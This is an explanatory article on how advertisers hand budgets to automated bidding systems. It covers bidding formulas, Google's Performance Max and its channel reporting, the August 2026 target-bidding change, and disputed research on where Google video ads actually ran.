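# What Advertisers Learned from Handing Budgets to Opaque Automated Bidding Systems

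## How an advertiser hands a budget to an automated bidder

Platforms such as Google and Meta sell most of their advertising space by auction. When someone types a search or opens an app, software collects bids from the advertisers who want to reach that person and picks a winner before the page finishes loading. Advertisers once set these bids themselves, but since the late 2010s they have handed more and more of the work to bidding software, usually the platform's own. They give it a budget and a goal, and it sets the bids.

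An advertiser is any organisation with something to promote. Larger advertisers often pay an agency to plan and run their campaigns. Site owners and app makers supply the ad space and take a share of the money, but on a search page or in a social feed, the platform itself owns the space. Advertisers who want to appear on many independent sites usually buy through a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids in many auctions at once. Some also hire an outside auditor, a measurement firm that checks whether the ads ran where the seller reported and whether people or bots saw them.

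### What the winner pays

Suppose three shops bid $3, $2 and $1 for the same click. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, $3. In a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, $2. A shop's bid in a second-price auction affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does, so a shop that values the click at $3 can bid $3. In a first-price auction it would do better to guess what the others will bid and bid slightly more.

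Google's search auction resembles a second-price auction. The winner pays just enough to beat the advertiser ranked below, as Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* explains, but Google ranks ads by a score that combines the bid with its own estimates of ad quality. Google switched its ad exchange, which sells space on other companies' sites, to first-price auctions in 2019.

On the same page, Google promises that an advertiser who sets a maximum price per click will never pay more than that maximum. The promise doesn't cover advertisers who use automated bidding tools or who have chosen adjustments that raise the bid.

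### Three degrees of delegation

Advertisers can give an automated bidder a little control or a lot. In the table, a keyword is a word or phrase an advertiser ties its ad to, and a conversion is an action the advertiser wants and counts, such as a purchase or a completed form.

| Degree | The advertiser decides | The system decides | The advertiser sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids | Maximum price per click for each keyword; adjustments for device, place and hour; ads; budget | Which ads win and what each winner pays | Clicks, cost and conversions for each keyword |
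| Automated bidding toward a target | Target cost or return; which actions count as conversions; keywords; ads; budget | Also the bid in every auction | The same totals, plus the average cost achieved beside the average aimed for |
| Fully automated campaign | Goal; budget; an optional target; text, images and video; hints about likely buyers; some exclusions | Also the audience, the placement and the final form of the ad | Results for the campaign, with partial breakdowns |

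Manual bidding is laborious. Advertisers change bids keyword by keyword or write rules, such as raising a bid by a set percentage when the ad appears too rarely. Google notes in *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a guide to its bidding tools, that advertisers short of time may revise only their top keywords in each round.

An advertiser who sets a target specifies a result instead of a price. The most common target is CPA, the average cost per conversion that the bidder should aim for. Another is ROAS, the sales value credited to the ads divided by what they cost. Advertisers can still adjust a CPA target by device. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, an advertiser with a $10 target can raise it by 40% for mobile phones, to $14, or lower it by 100% to keep its ads off phones. Some campaigns still allow upper and lower limits on the bid, but Google advises against them. Google's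 automated bidding ignores the adjustments for location and time of day that manual bidders used on its search and display networks.

Advertisers now judge totals instead of single auctions. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes them checking cumulative spending, impressions, clicks, conversions and average costs, and then adjusting their settings. Google reports an "average target CPA", weighted by traffic, which can differ from the target the advertiser entered because it includes device adjustments and past changes. Google recommends judging the system against that average.

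In fully automated campaigns, the advertiser delegates nearly everything else too. Google's version, Performance Max, buys space on Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google's other channels through one campaign, and uses the advertiser's description of its customers as a hint, not a limit (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Performance Max*). These campaigns have no ad groups or individual ads in the older sense, so a software query for either returns no rows. Meta's equivalent, Advantage+, also treats most of what an advertiser enters about its audience as a suggestion. In practice, only location and minimum age are hard limits.

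### A target bid, worked through

A mattress shop might set a target CPA of $50. When someone searches for a mattress, Google's model estimates a 2% chance that a click from this person leads to an order. The system multiplies the two numbers and bids $1.00 for the click. Fifty such clicks should produce one order and cost $50 in total. If the model estimated a 0.5% chance for the next searcher, the bid would be 25 cents; at 6% it would be $3.00.

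The shop sets the $50 target, and Google estimates the 2% from the shop's record of past conversions and what it can observe about the search and the searcher. The shop also chooses which actions count as conversions, and the system works toward only those. If a campaign has a history, Google recommends a target based on its average cost per conversion over the previous 30 days.

On websites, auctions compare prices per impression (one showing of an ad to one viewer), so a click bid has to be converted first. Google's *Display Smart Bidding User Guide*, written when the company still called its ad service AdWords, describes converting the bid into a CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. If one viewer in 200 clicks, a thousand impressions bring five clicks, so a $1.00 click bid becomes a $5.00 CPM. Google then compares that CPM with the other bids, including those from outside DSPs.

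Multiplying target by prediction gives exactly the right answer in a first-price auction. Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, writes the bid as

bid = μ × T × p

where T is the target, p the predicted chance of a conversion and μ a multiplier that the bidder applies in every auction. For an advertiser with no budget limit the best multiplier is 1. Anything higher would push the average cost over the target, and anything lower would win fewer conversions.

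In a second-price auction the winner usually pays less than its bid, so a shop that bids $1.00 ends up below its target cost per order and can bid higher. It has no reason to bid lower, because any click it wins for $1.00 or less costs at most $50 per expected order. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) includes this minimum bid in its model of how these systems bid.

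How much higher the bid should go depends on what the extra clicks cost. For example, the shop might bid on two batches of 1,000 clicks, where each click has a 2% chance of an order. Rivals' bids set the price at $0.60 a click in one batch and $1.30 in the other. With bids of $1.00, the shop wins only the cheaper batch and pays $600 for 20 orders, or $30 each. With bids of $1.40, it wins both batches and pays $1,900 for 40 orders, or $47.50 each, but the additional 20 orders cost $65 apiece. Because the average is still under $50, a system told to get as many orders as possible at an average of $50 will bid $1.40.

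The general formula appears in the standard survey of the field, written by a large group of researchers at Google. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, treat the bidder's task as a problem of choosing which auctions to win, subject to limits on spending. For an advertiser with a target and no binding budget, the best bid in a second-price auction comes to

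bid = (T + 1/α) × p

Here α is the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of room under the target would buy. In the mattress example 1/α is $20, which gives ($50 + $20) × 0.02 = $1.40. Nobody knows α in advance, so the software estimates it from past data and keeps correcting it as results come in. Google describes this behaviour to advertisers, saying that when costs have been running below the target, its algorithms may raise bids until the two align.

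A target is therefore an average and not a cap, as Google states. Hitting it also depends on an accurate prediction. If the true chance of an order is 1% and not 2%, the shop's $1 clicks cost it $100 per order in a first-price auction, even though the formula worked as designed. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces the uncertainty about a click's value to the predicted conversion rate and tests bidding methods that correct for it. The shop sees its average cost per order rise but not the prediction for any one click. Because Google recommends judging performance over periods with at least 30 conversions, the shop would spend about $1,500 at its target before it could judge the results fairly.

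### Why advertisers gave up the bid

The simplest reason to automate bidding is the number of auctions. Google writes that its bidding software sets "millions of unique bids every second" across campaigns, and no marketing department can consider a separate price for each auction it enters. A manual bid applies one price to every search that matches the keyword. Google gives the example of a shoe retailer whose keyword "boots" matches both "leather boots" and "boot repairs", though only the first searcher is likely to buy.

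Advertisers also lack the information that such pricing would need. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists signals its system can use at the moment of the auction, including the browser, the exact wording of the search, and how recently the person visited the advertiser's site. Manual bidders can adjust for some signals, such as device and location, but Google reserves others, and combinations of signals, for its own bidder. A single advertiser could not collect some of these, such as how its price for a product compares with the prices of the other advertisers in the same auction.

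Combinations of signals matter because adjusting bids for one signal alone can set them wrongly. Google describes a mortgage lender that finds phone users 20% less likely to convert and cuts its phone bids by 20%. The lender then bids too little in the mornings, when people research loans on their phones before work. The example favours Google's product, but the logic is sound, because an average adjustment cannot follow a pattern that changes by the hour.

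Apple gave Meta's customers a further push toward automation in April 2021, when it released iOS 14.5 with App Tracking Transparency. The feature removed most of the device identifiers Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Rijo (2026) argues in *Explaining Advantage+* that Meta built its automated suite because of this loss. Filling the gap with statistical models took more data than any one advertiser had, so Meta took over the work and advertisers stopped specifying who should see their ads.

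The dates suggest that privacy changes explain only part of the story. Google reported that more than 80% of its advertisers were using automated bidding between 16 March and 12 April 2021, before Apple's release reached phones later that month. Search advertising had already gone over to automation for reasons of volume and information. (The figure counts advertisers and not money, and it includes simple strategies, such as buying the most clicks for a budget, that involve no target at all. Google has not published a newer one.)

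Meta (2025) told investors that the annual run rate of spending through its "completely end-to-end AI-powered ad tools" had passed $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the trade publication PPC Land put the run rate of the Advantage+ suite above $75 billion. Meta's total advertising revenue for that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion at an annual rate, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). On those numbers, a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue comes through the suite.

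### One company on both sides of the sale

When the mattress shop advertises on Google Search with a target CPA, Google owns the ad space, runs the auction, estimates the chance of an order and sets the shop's bid. An estate agent who represented the seller, ran the auction and also bid for the buyer would face questions about conflicts of interest. The same questions apply to Google, though the answer is more complicated than Google wanting to overcharge.

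Advertisers and the platform can both benefit from more conversions. Aggarwal and colleagues use a measure called liquid welfare, which adds up, across advertisers, the smaller of each one's budget and the value of its conversions at its stated target. The platform's revenue can't exceed this total as long as bidders respect their limits. A platform that wants more revenue from advertisers with targets therefore has a reason to find them more conversions. This is the best argument for trusting the arrangement.

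The disagreement is over the money between the target and the actual cost. Revenue equals liquid welfare only when every advertiser spends up to its target or its budget, and the platform does not receive whatever an advertiser saves below that limit. Suppose an order is worth $50 to the mattress shop before advertising costs. The 20 cheap orders cost $600 and leave it $400 ahead. When the system buys the second batch as well, the shop pays $1,900 for 40 orders worth $2,000 and is only $100 ahead. The campaign has met its target and doubled its orders, but the shop has made $300 less profit while Google has collected $1,300 more.

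This can happen without bad faith, because the goal doesn't reward saving money. A bidder that maximises conversions under a target only has to keep cost within a limit. A bidder that maximises profit subtracts every dollar of cost from the value it wins, so it would have stopped at the cheap batch. The survey covers both kinds and suggests that advertisers favour the first partly because it is difficult to put a money value on each conversion. It cites an account from organisational economics in which a company's decision-makers give the department that does the buying a simple goal with clear limits.

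The shop could protect itself with a lower target. At $30, the system would buy the cheap batch and stop. But the shop would first have to learn that one batch costs $30 and the other $65, which it can't tell from its $47.50 average. Google offers simulations of the trade-off between cost and volume, as well as controlled experiments, but it runs both itself.

The gap between targets and actual costs became a practical matter on 17 August 2026, when Google began updating how it bids for campaigns that run out of budget. Google wrote that the aim was to make their performance "more consistent and predictable". Rijo describes the effect as a push toward the stated target and away from the lower cost that such campaigns had been achieving. If a shop with a $7,000 budget and a $50 target had been paying $35 an order, a full move to the target would get it 140 orders instead of 200 for the same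 $7,000, and Google would have more clicks to sell to others. Google warned of temporary fluctuations and provided a tool for adjusting targets beforehand, so the shop could in principle keep its old cost by resetting its target to $35. Advertisers who had treated the target as a loose upper bound had reason to be surprised by the higher costs.

A second-price auction is safe for an advertiser who bids its true value only if the seller does not raise the minimum price after seeing the bids. Perlroth and Mehta, in 2023 work summarised by Aggarwal and colleagues, model a platform that can change its rules in this way. They find that even a profit-maximising advertiser then prefers to bid through a target for average cost. The target still limits average cost whatever the platform does to individual prices, whereas an advertiser who bids its true value for each click reveals that value to the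 seller. The platform also gains, because advertisers without the option of a target would cut their bids so sharply that its revenue would fall. Delegation can therefore be a sensible response to distrust of the platform. But the target protects the advertiser only as far as conversions are counted accurately, and the platform often helps to count them.

Classical auction theory assumes that buyers privately know what an item is worth to them. Xing and colleagues assume the reverse for automated bidding. The platform can estimate what each impression is worth to each advertiser, and the advertiser privately knows only its budget and target, which it has to enter into the platform's form. Whether it should enter them truthfully is an open question. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the second-price auction, which gives ordinary bidders a reason to bid truthfully, does not always reward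 advertisers for submitting their true target to an automated bidder.

Advertisers always have an interest in accurate predictions, but a platform can sometimes earn more from less accurate ones. Badanidiyuru, who works at Uber, shows that better predictions are guaranteed to raise revenue in first-price auctions among advertisers who have targets and no budget limits. In second-price auctions, or when budgets limit bidding, he constructs cases where a finer prediction model lowers the platform's revenue, for instance because bidders concentrate on the few impressions that suit them and compete less for the rest. These cases are possibilities, not measurements, and a platform that predicted badly would presumably lose customers.

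An independent bidder would remove part of the conflict, and the survey notes that third parties run such systems. They are at a disadvantage on Google's own search pages, because Google reserves for its own bidder the signals that make it useful to set a separate bid for each auction. Google lets advertisers combine the two, with outside software adjusting the targets while Google's system sets the bids.

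## Google's Performance Max and the missing channel report

Google introduced Performance Max as a beta test in 2020. By April 2025 more than a million advertisers were using it, according to Tal Akabas, who directs product management for Google Ads, in *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max* (2025). Online retailers relied on it heavily. At Smarter Ecommerce, which manages Google ads for shops, it accounted for nearly 82% of ad costs at its peak in May 2024, according to company data in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads for ecommerce is a game of PMax, PMax, Pmax!* Yet advertisers still could not look up how much of their money Google had spent on each channel, such as Search, YouTube or Gmail.

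### What goes in, and what the system decides

To set up a campaign, the mattress shop would enter a daily budget, choose the conversions it wants and upload headlines, descriptions, images and videos, which Google calls assets. It needs at least three headlines and images in two shapes. If it supplies no video, the system makes one. A retailer can instead link its product feed, a file that lists its goods with their prices and pictures. The shop can also set a target CPA or ROAS. Rijo notes that the campaign can bid only for the most conversions or the highest conversion value.

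In each auction, Performance Max chooses among Search, Shopping listings, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover feed, the Display Network (other companies' sites and apps) and search partners (other companies' search pages that carry Google's ads). It assembles an ad from the shop's materials and sets the bid. If the shop allows it, the system also picks the page that visitors land on and writes a headline to match. Google warns in *About Performance Max campaigns* that a video it generates may feature one product while the link leads to another.

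An ordinary search campaign gives the shop much more control and information. The shop can put "memory foam" keywords in one ad group and "children's mattress" keywords in another, write different ads for each, and see how many orders each group brought and what they cost. Performance Max instead uses asset groups, up to 100 per campaign, which are bundles of materials on one theme that the system recombines automatically. The shop can't set a bid for a keyword, and because the target applies to the whole campaign, it needs a separate campaign to set a different target for children's mattresses.

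Much of what the shop can still tell the system takes the form of signals, which Google treats as hints. An audience signal might be a list of past customers, and a search theme is a phrase that describes what buyers might type. If the shop enters "people who have just moved house", Google may still show its ads to students who have lived in the same room for three years, because signals don't limit who sees the ads.

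Performance Max has to follow the advertiser's instructions, and most of the instructions Google has added let the advertiser forbid something. The clearest example is the negative keyword. If a shop lists "inflatable", the system can't bid on searches that contain the word, such as "inflatable mattress". Until October 2026, however, advertisers had no setting for moving money from one channel to another.

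Many advertisers run Performance Max alongside an ordinary search campaign. When a search exactly matches a keyword in the search campaign, Google gives that campaign priority, with some exceptions. For instance, if the search campaign is limited by its budget, Performance Max may serve the ad instead, even when the person typed the advertiser's own name.

Google openly recommends Performance Max to advertisers who don't want to restrict where their ads appear. An advertiser can reasonably agree to that and still want to know where the ads appeared.

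### Why Google withheld the figures

When an advertiser asked in Google's help centre why Performance Max had no results by channel, a spokesperson replied that Google "intentionally" left them out because the average return of a single channel could be misleading. Search Engine Land's *Google says Performance Max 'intentionally' doesn't show channel-specific KPIs* reproduces the exchange, along with a critical paraphrase by Julie Bacchini, who runs a marketing firm: "Trust us to always do what's best." Google did not blame privacy law or lost tracking data, and AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google's Performance Max* found no privacy rationale for the omission.

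Google's argument turns on the difference between average and marginal cost. The marginal cost is what the next conversion costs, and Google's *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization* calls the idea foundational to how the system divides money among channels. Suppose the mattress shop has spent $3,000 so far, and that someone could see everything:

| | Search | YouTube |
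|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Orders so far | 50 | 20 |
| Average cost per order | $40 | $50 |
| Orders the next $500 would buy | 5 | 8 |
| Cost of each of those orders | $100 | $62.50 |

The next $500 would bring eight orders on YouTube but only five on Search, even though Search does better on average. Only so many people search for a mattress in a given week, and the shop already wins most of the cheap clicks, so to get more it has to outbid rivals for expensive ones. On YouTube, the shop can still reach plenty of likely buyers. A manager who saw only the averages would put the money into Search.

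She might also make things worse by moving money that is already well spent. If the last $500 spent on YouTube brought nine orders, moving it to Search would lose those nine and gain five.

The general rule is short. Let S(x) be the number of orders that x dollars buy on Search, and Y(y) the number that y dollars buy on YouTube. With a budget B and diminishing returns on both channels, total orders are highest where

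S′(x) = Y′(B − x)

that is, where one more dollar would buy the same number of orders on either channel. The averages S(x)/x and Y(y)/y don't appear in the condition. In the example the shop hasn't reached this point, and the system should be shifting money toward YouTube, the channel with the worse average.

Google is right about the arithmetic, but the averages are still useful to advertisers. When each extra order on a channel costs more than the one before, the next order will cost at least as much as the average. If YouTube orders have cost a shop $500 each on average, the next one will cost at least $500, so the shop can see that something is wrong without knowing its marginal returns.

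Without the channel figures, the shop sees only that it spent $3,000 and got 70 orders, at about $43 each. Those totals fit the table above, but they would fit equally well if Search had brought 68 orders for its $2,000 and YouTube had brought two for its $1,000. In that case the shop would have done better to keep the $1,000. The shop can't test Google's claim that the system finds the best next order or a critic's suspicion that it wastes money on poor ad space, because both are consistent with the same totals.

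Searches for the advertiser's own name make the total even harder to interpret. AdExchanger describes advertisers' alarm when they found that Performance Max was buying ads on their own brand names, so it was credited at low cost with purchases people were about to make anyway. Suppose 30 of the shop's 70 orders came from people who typed its name, at $5 an order. The other 40 then cost about $71 each, well above a $50 target, while the campaign as a whole appears to beat it. Even with a full set of channel figures, the shop would need a sales experiment to learn how many of those 30 people would have bought without the ad.

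Akabas later gave AdExchanger a softer version of Google's reasoning. Akabas said the company worried that advertisers would misread detailed figures or not know how to use them, and wanted them to move beyond buying one channel at a time. The second motive deserves some weight because an advertiser who distrusts YouTube and sees a $50 average there will probably stop buying its ads, perhaps wrongly, and Google will lose those sales. Withholding the numbers could protect both the advertiser's results and Google's sales, and outsiders had no way to separate the two.

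### What came back between 2023 and 2026

Google restored controls and reports gradually. Rijo gives dates for several of them, and Google dates others in its announcements, including *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025). Brand exclusions and partial placement reports were already available when Akabas announced the channel report in April 2025.

| Date | Addition | What an advertiser can do with it | Where it stops |
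|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Search themes, up to 25 per asset group (50 from May 2025) | Suggest searches to bid on | The system may bid on others |
| Before April 2025 | Brand exclusions | Keep ads off searches for chosen brands, including its own | No full list of the remaining searches |
| Before April 2025 | Partial placement reports | See some of the sites and videos that carried the ads | No cost for each channel |
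| March 2025 | Up to 10,000 negative keywords per account | Bar words from every campaign at once | Search and Shopping only |
| During 2025 | Negative keywords for a single campaign, with reusable lists from August | Bar words from one campaign or a chosen set | Search and Shopping only |
| April to August 2025 | Search terms report | Read what people typed before they saw the ad | Nothing about ads outside search |
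| Mid-2025 | Channel report | Compare clicks, conversions and cost on seven channels | No data before 6 June 2025 and no control over the split |
| August 2025 | Device and age limits for all campaigns | Exclude phones, say, or an age group | No say over channels |
| October 2026 | Channel priorities and spending caps | Rank or cap search partners and the Display Network | Search and YouTube stay in one tier |

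Advertisers can overestimate how much negative keywords control. In Google's example, a luxury retailer lists "cheap" and "bargain" and applies the list to several campaigns. The list keeps its ads away from bargain hunters on Search and Shopping, but has no effect on the YouTube videos, Gmail inboxes or websites where the same campaigns also spend money. Google adds that these keywords "aren't always needed", since the system is supposed to find good search traffic by itself.

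Search terms reporting was a bigger concession. A search term is what a person typed, and Akabas promised the same detail that advertisers get from ordinary search and shopping campaigns. (Those reports had been shrinking, a subject of the antitrust trial.) Advertisers could now find unwelcome searches and write negative keywords to block them, where before they had to guess at the words.

The channel report opened as a beta in the weeks after Akabas's announcement. It shows advertisers impressions, clicks, conversions, conversion value and cost for Search, YouTube, Display, Discover, Gmail, Maps and search partners. Advertisers can also separate out video ads and ads built from a product feed, and see why a channel isn't getting any money. Maps, for example, may get none because a store address is missing. Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* doesn't list marginal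 cost among the metrics, although Google had argued for years that it was the number that mattered. The mattress shop could now find out that Search orders cost an average of $40 and YouTube orders $50, but not that their marginal costs were $100 and $62.50.

The report disappointed some of the people who had asked for it. Michelle Merklin runs search advertising at Tinuiti, an agency with hundreds of Google Ads clients. She told Digiday's *Google is slowly opening its black box* that she saw little value in the report beyond checking Performance Max for problems, because advertisers couldn't act on what they found. She also had to export each campaign separately to see a client's overall trend. Google fixed this in March 2026 by adding downloads for a whole account, according to TechWyse's *Google Adds Channel Diagnostics to Performance Max*.

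Google acknowledges in its help pages that advertisers "can't directly control budget allocation per channel". If a campaign relies on a channel that doesn't suit the brand, Google suggests supplying better materials for the other channels, improving the signals or excluding particular placements. It also suggests an ordinary search campaign for advertisers who want more manual control. Jamie MacEwan of the research firm Enders Analysis similarly told Digiday that advertisers could run separate campaigns for the channels they want, but said this takes a lot of extra work and gives up the automation they came for.

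Shamsul Chowdhury of the agency Jellyfish praised the report but expected it to backfire if advertisers put everything into whichever channel appeared to convert best. Google has long made the same argument about averages, but Chowdhury doesn't sell the ad space, and the worked example supports him. Still, the risk seems a reason to publish marginal figures beside the averages. Agencies make judgements with imperfect numbers every day, and the report at least lets an advertiser who ruins a good campaign see what it did.

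Google is extending the same seven channel labels to ordinary Search and Shopping campaigns in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads Search and Shopping campaigns gain channel reporting in 2027*). That should make these campaigns easier to compare with Performance Max, but the labels need careful reading. An ad on a YouTube search results page counts as YouTube, not as search. Shopping has no label of its own, so retailers have to filter for ads that use product data to find their Shopping ads.

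### Where the budgets turned out to go

The available figures on how Performance Max divides spending among channels all come from agencies and software firms that run campaigns and know mainly their own clients. These firms agree that Performance Max spends most of a shop's budget on something close to traditional product advertising.

Tinuiti put video at less than 10% of Performance Max spending in its benchmark report for the second quarter of 2025. Merklin told Digiday that video mattered much less than Google had wanted advertisers to think, and that the product was more of a search campaign than Google had suggested. Digiday doesn't report how many campaigns Tinuiti's figure is based on. Google's channel data begin on 6 June, so the new report can cover only the last few weeks of that quarter.

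Smarter Ecommerce had reached a similar view before the channel report existed. In its data, about 90% of Performance Max costs came from ads built on product feeds. KampaignLab's *Performance Max* (2026), on an agency blog, gives a later and wider range of 74% to 97%, which it attributes to an analysis of more than 4,000 campaigns. That range is second-hand and is weaker evidence than the other two figures.

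A retailer with a 90% feed-based share could still be spending a fair amount outside Google Search, because Google's category of ads using product data includes Shopping listings on Search, YouTube's search pages, Maps and partner sites, as well as Display ads that show people products they have already looked at. The vendors' clients are also mostly not the advertisers with the most to fear. A law firm or software company with no product feed doesn't give the system the obvious place to spend that a shop with a good feed does, and none of these figures cover such advertisers separately.

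With those limits, the numbers are evidence against the worst suspicion, that Google was quietly using retailers' budgets to fill unsold video space. They also weaken Google's reason for secrecy. If most of a retailer's money goes to product ads, a table showing this probably wouldn't have scared the retailer away from YouTube. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce published a long independent report on Performance Max in 2025. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report* (2025), he concluded that it works quite well but that advertisers might not like how it works. By then, Performance Max's share of costs in his company's data had fallen about six points from its 2024 peak.

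### The change of 17 August 2026

Soon after advertisers began to see where their money went, Google changed what a target means for campaigns whose daily budget is too small to buy everything available at that target. The change covers Search, Shopping, Performance Max, travel campaigns and Demand Gen, Google's campaign type for YouTube, Discover and Gmail.

Before the change, the system lowered its bids in such campaigns to make the budget last. Lower bids win cheaper clicks, so the campaigns paid less per conversion than their targets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target that has been getting conversions for $5. From 17 August, its cost per conversion would move toward $10.

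Google's reason was predictability. An advertiser paying $5 per conversion against a $10 target might double its budget, expecting twice as many conversions at $5. It would get fewer, because the extra money could only buy clicks that its lower bids had been losing. Under the new rule the cost stays near $10 at any budget, so the advertiser knows what more money will buy. Google says in its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that the change won't directly increase anyone's spending. That is true because the budget still caps spending, but such an advertiser gets fewer conversions for the same money.

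The new rule is hard to reconcile with Google's defence of Performance Max, which asked advertisers to ignore the averages because the system always looked for the most cost-efficient next conversion. A budget-limited campaign with a target now misses some cheap conversions later in the day because it has already spent the money on more expensive ones. Google tells advertisers who want the most from a fixed budget to drop the target and choose a strategy that maximises conversions. This works, but it removes their only limit on average cost.

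Google announced the change in June, emailed advertisers on 2 July and released a tool for adjusting targets on 6 July. Google did not change any targets itself, so advertisers who missed the notices paid the higher cost by default. The tool made no suggestion for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so the smallest advertisers had to work out new targets on their own.

The best evidence on what followed again comes from Smarter Ecommerce. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign in the company's data had been beating its ROAS target by about 20%, and that this surplus had almost gone within three weeks. A shop with a $1,000 budget and a target of $4 in sales per ad dollar would have gone from about $4,800 in credited sales to $4,000. One British homeware retailer's price per click rose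 from about 17p to 27p in a week. The company's hosts thought Google had identified a real problem and done what it promised, but much faster than the smooth transition it had described. The data cover only one firm's campaigns and the report includes no response from Google, but the results match what Google said would happen.

Ryan's charts, which Schwartz (2026) published in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, show click prices rising for budget-limited campaigns while cheap clicks became available to everyone else. Kirk Williams, a commenter, asked whether Google had in effect improved the system for everyone except budget-limited advertisers, and Schwartz agreed. Retailers with fixed budgets therefore faced higher click prices, while most of the benefit went to their better-funded competitors.

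Google warned that the change may also move money between channels in Performance Max, but did not say in which direction. Google's *Optimization tips for channel performance* advises advertisers to raise budgets or relax targets to reach more channels. A campaign that suddenly bids closer to its target can likewise win auctions it used to lose, so some of the money may well have gone to channels it had rarely bought. Advertisers can at least check for this in the channel report.

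### Priorities and caps in October 2026

Nine days after the August change began, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* (2026) described a control Google was testing that let advertisers loosen or tighten the cost goal for each channel separately, including Search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps. The mattress shop could have used it to favor YouTube and see how its orders changed.

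The control that Google released to everyone on 14 October is coarser. An advertiser can mark a channel as high or low priority, and the system funds high-priority channels first. The advertiser can also cap a low-priority channel at a share of the average daily budget. In Google's example, reported in *Channel prioritization* (Rijo, 2026), the system aims for about $50 a day with a 5% cap on a $1,000 budget. Google says it won't spend on a channel capped at 0%, but that any higher cap is "best-effort" and spending may sometimes exceed it.

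Performance Max, however, groups Search, YouTube, Maps, Gmail and Discover into a single tier called "Google channels". The advertiser can rank or limit only search partners and the Display Network, where ads have often appeared on sites that advertisers did not choose. Six years after the beta, the shop can see that YouTube orders cost more than Search orders on average, but it still can't set Performance Max to favour either one.

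The priorities also do little unless a campaign runs short of budget. If it has a target and an ample budget, the system is already buying every auction that meets the target, so a low-priority label generally changes nothing. Yet in its guidance on the August change, Google advises advertisers to keep the daily budget comfortably above what they usually spend. Those who follow that advice will have to rely on the caps instead.

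## Google ads on sites and children's channels that advertisers did not choose

Advertisers wanted to keep Performance Max off search partners for years before Google let them cap that channel in October 2026. Complaints grew in November 2023, when Adalytics, a research firm that helps advertisers check where their campaigns run, found search ads from large brands and government agencies on pornographic, pirate and sanctioned websites. Between June and November 2023, Adalytics published three reports on Google, each combining technical traces of ads with campaign data from advertisers.

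Google disputed all three. According to DW's *Google accused of placing ads on sanctioned web pages* (2023), it also pointed out that analytics firms gain from distrust because it helps them sell their services. That is a fair reason for caution about Adalytics, but Google was also defending its own sales, and it held most of the data that could have settled the argument.

### Video ads outside YouTube

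The June report was about TrueView, a YouTube ad format that viewers can skip after five seconds. Under the usual pricing, an advertiser pays only when someone watches for 30 seconds, finishes a shorter ad or interacts with it. Google also places these ads on other companies' sites and apps, which it calls Google video partners. It requires that ads there have the sound on by default, run alongside real video content and not start just because a visitor scrolls down the page.

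In *Did Google mislead advertisers about TrueView skippable in-stream ads*, Adalytics checked whether partners followed these rules. When a web page requests a video ad from Google, the request includes settings for whether the player is muted and whether it starts by itself. The returned file identifies the ad as TrueView. Public archives record these exchanges when automated browsers load millions of pages. Adalytics searched the archives, inspected some sites by hand, and listed more than 40,000 websites where the ads ran silently, started by themselves, sat out of sight or had no video around them. It then compared the list with advertisers' placement reports, which show how much money went to each site.

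One consumer goods brand spent over $75,000 on a TrueView campaign, but only 20% of it went to YouTube. The rest was spread over more than 8,000 websites and 5,000 apps, including Candy Crush Saga. On some New York Times articles, the ads played silently behind the subscription notice, where readers could neither see nor skip them. Ads that nobody can skip tend to run to the end, which is what the advertiser pays for. Adalytics calculated that in some campaigns, 42% to 75% of the budget went to sites and apps that did not meet Google's standards.

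The most widely repeated figure was 80%. MediaPost's *Google Disputes Report It Violates Its TrueView Ad Placement Standards* described it as the share of the time that Google broke its own standards on third-party sites. In the report, the figure is 80.7%, the share of spending on partner websites that went to sites on Adalytics' list. An infrastructure company that put 62.5% of its budget into partner websites therefore had about half its total budget on listed sites. At the same rate, an advertiser that put 5% into partner websites would have had about 4% of its total budget on listed sites.

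The method probably overstates the problem too. Google's placement reports listed the site but not the page, so Adalytics counted a site with both proper and faulty ads as entirely faulty. It listed The New York Times, for example, even though the paper's video section ran the ads properly. All the campaigns came from advertisers who had not opted out of partner sites, and advertisers with a problem may be more likely to share their data. Adalytics also couldn't tell whether Google had billed advertisers for the faulty ads or later credited the charges.

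Marvin Renaud, Google's director of global video solutions, replied in *Transparency and brand safety on Google Video Partners* (2023) that the 80% claim was "utterly false" and cited three outside firms. Pixability found that 11% of the ads in its clients' video campaigns ran on partner sites, and Integral Ad Science (IAS) put the share at 21% for campaigns that used both YouTube and partners. DoubleVerify, which, like IAS, checks ad quality for advertisers, found that 93% of partner ads were viewable and 78% were audible.

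The typical advertiser had far less money on partner sites than the advertisers in Adalytics' examples. In DoubleVerify's *Fostering Trust and Transparency Throughout the Ad Ecosystem*, partners account for about 3.1% of the 230 billion impressions the firm monitored in the first half of 2023.

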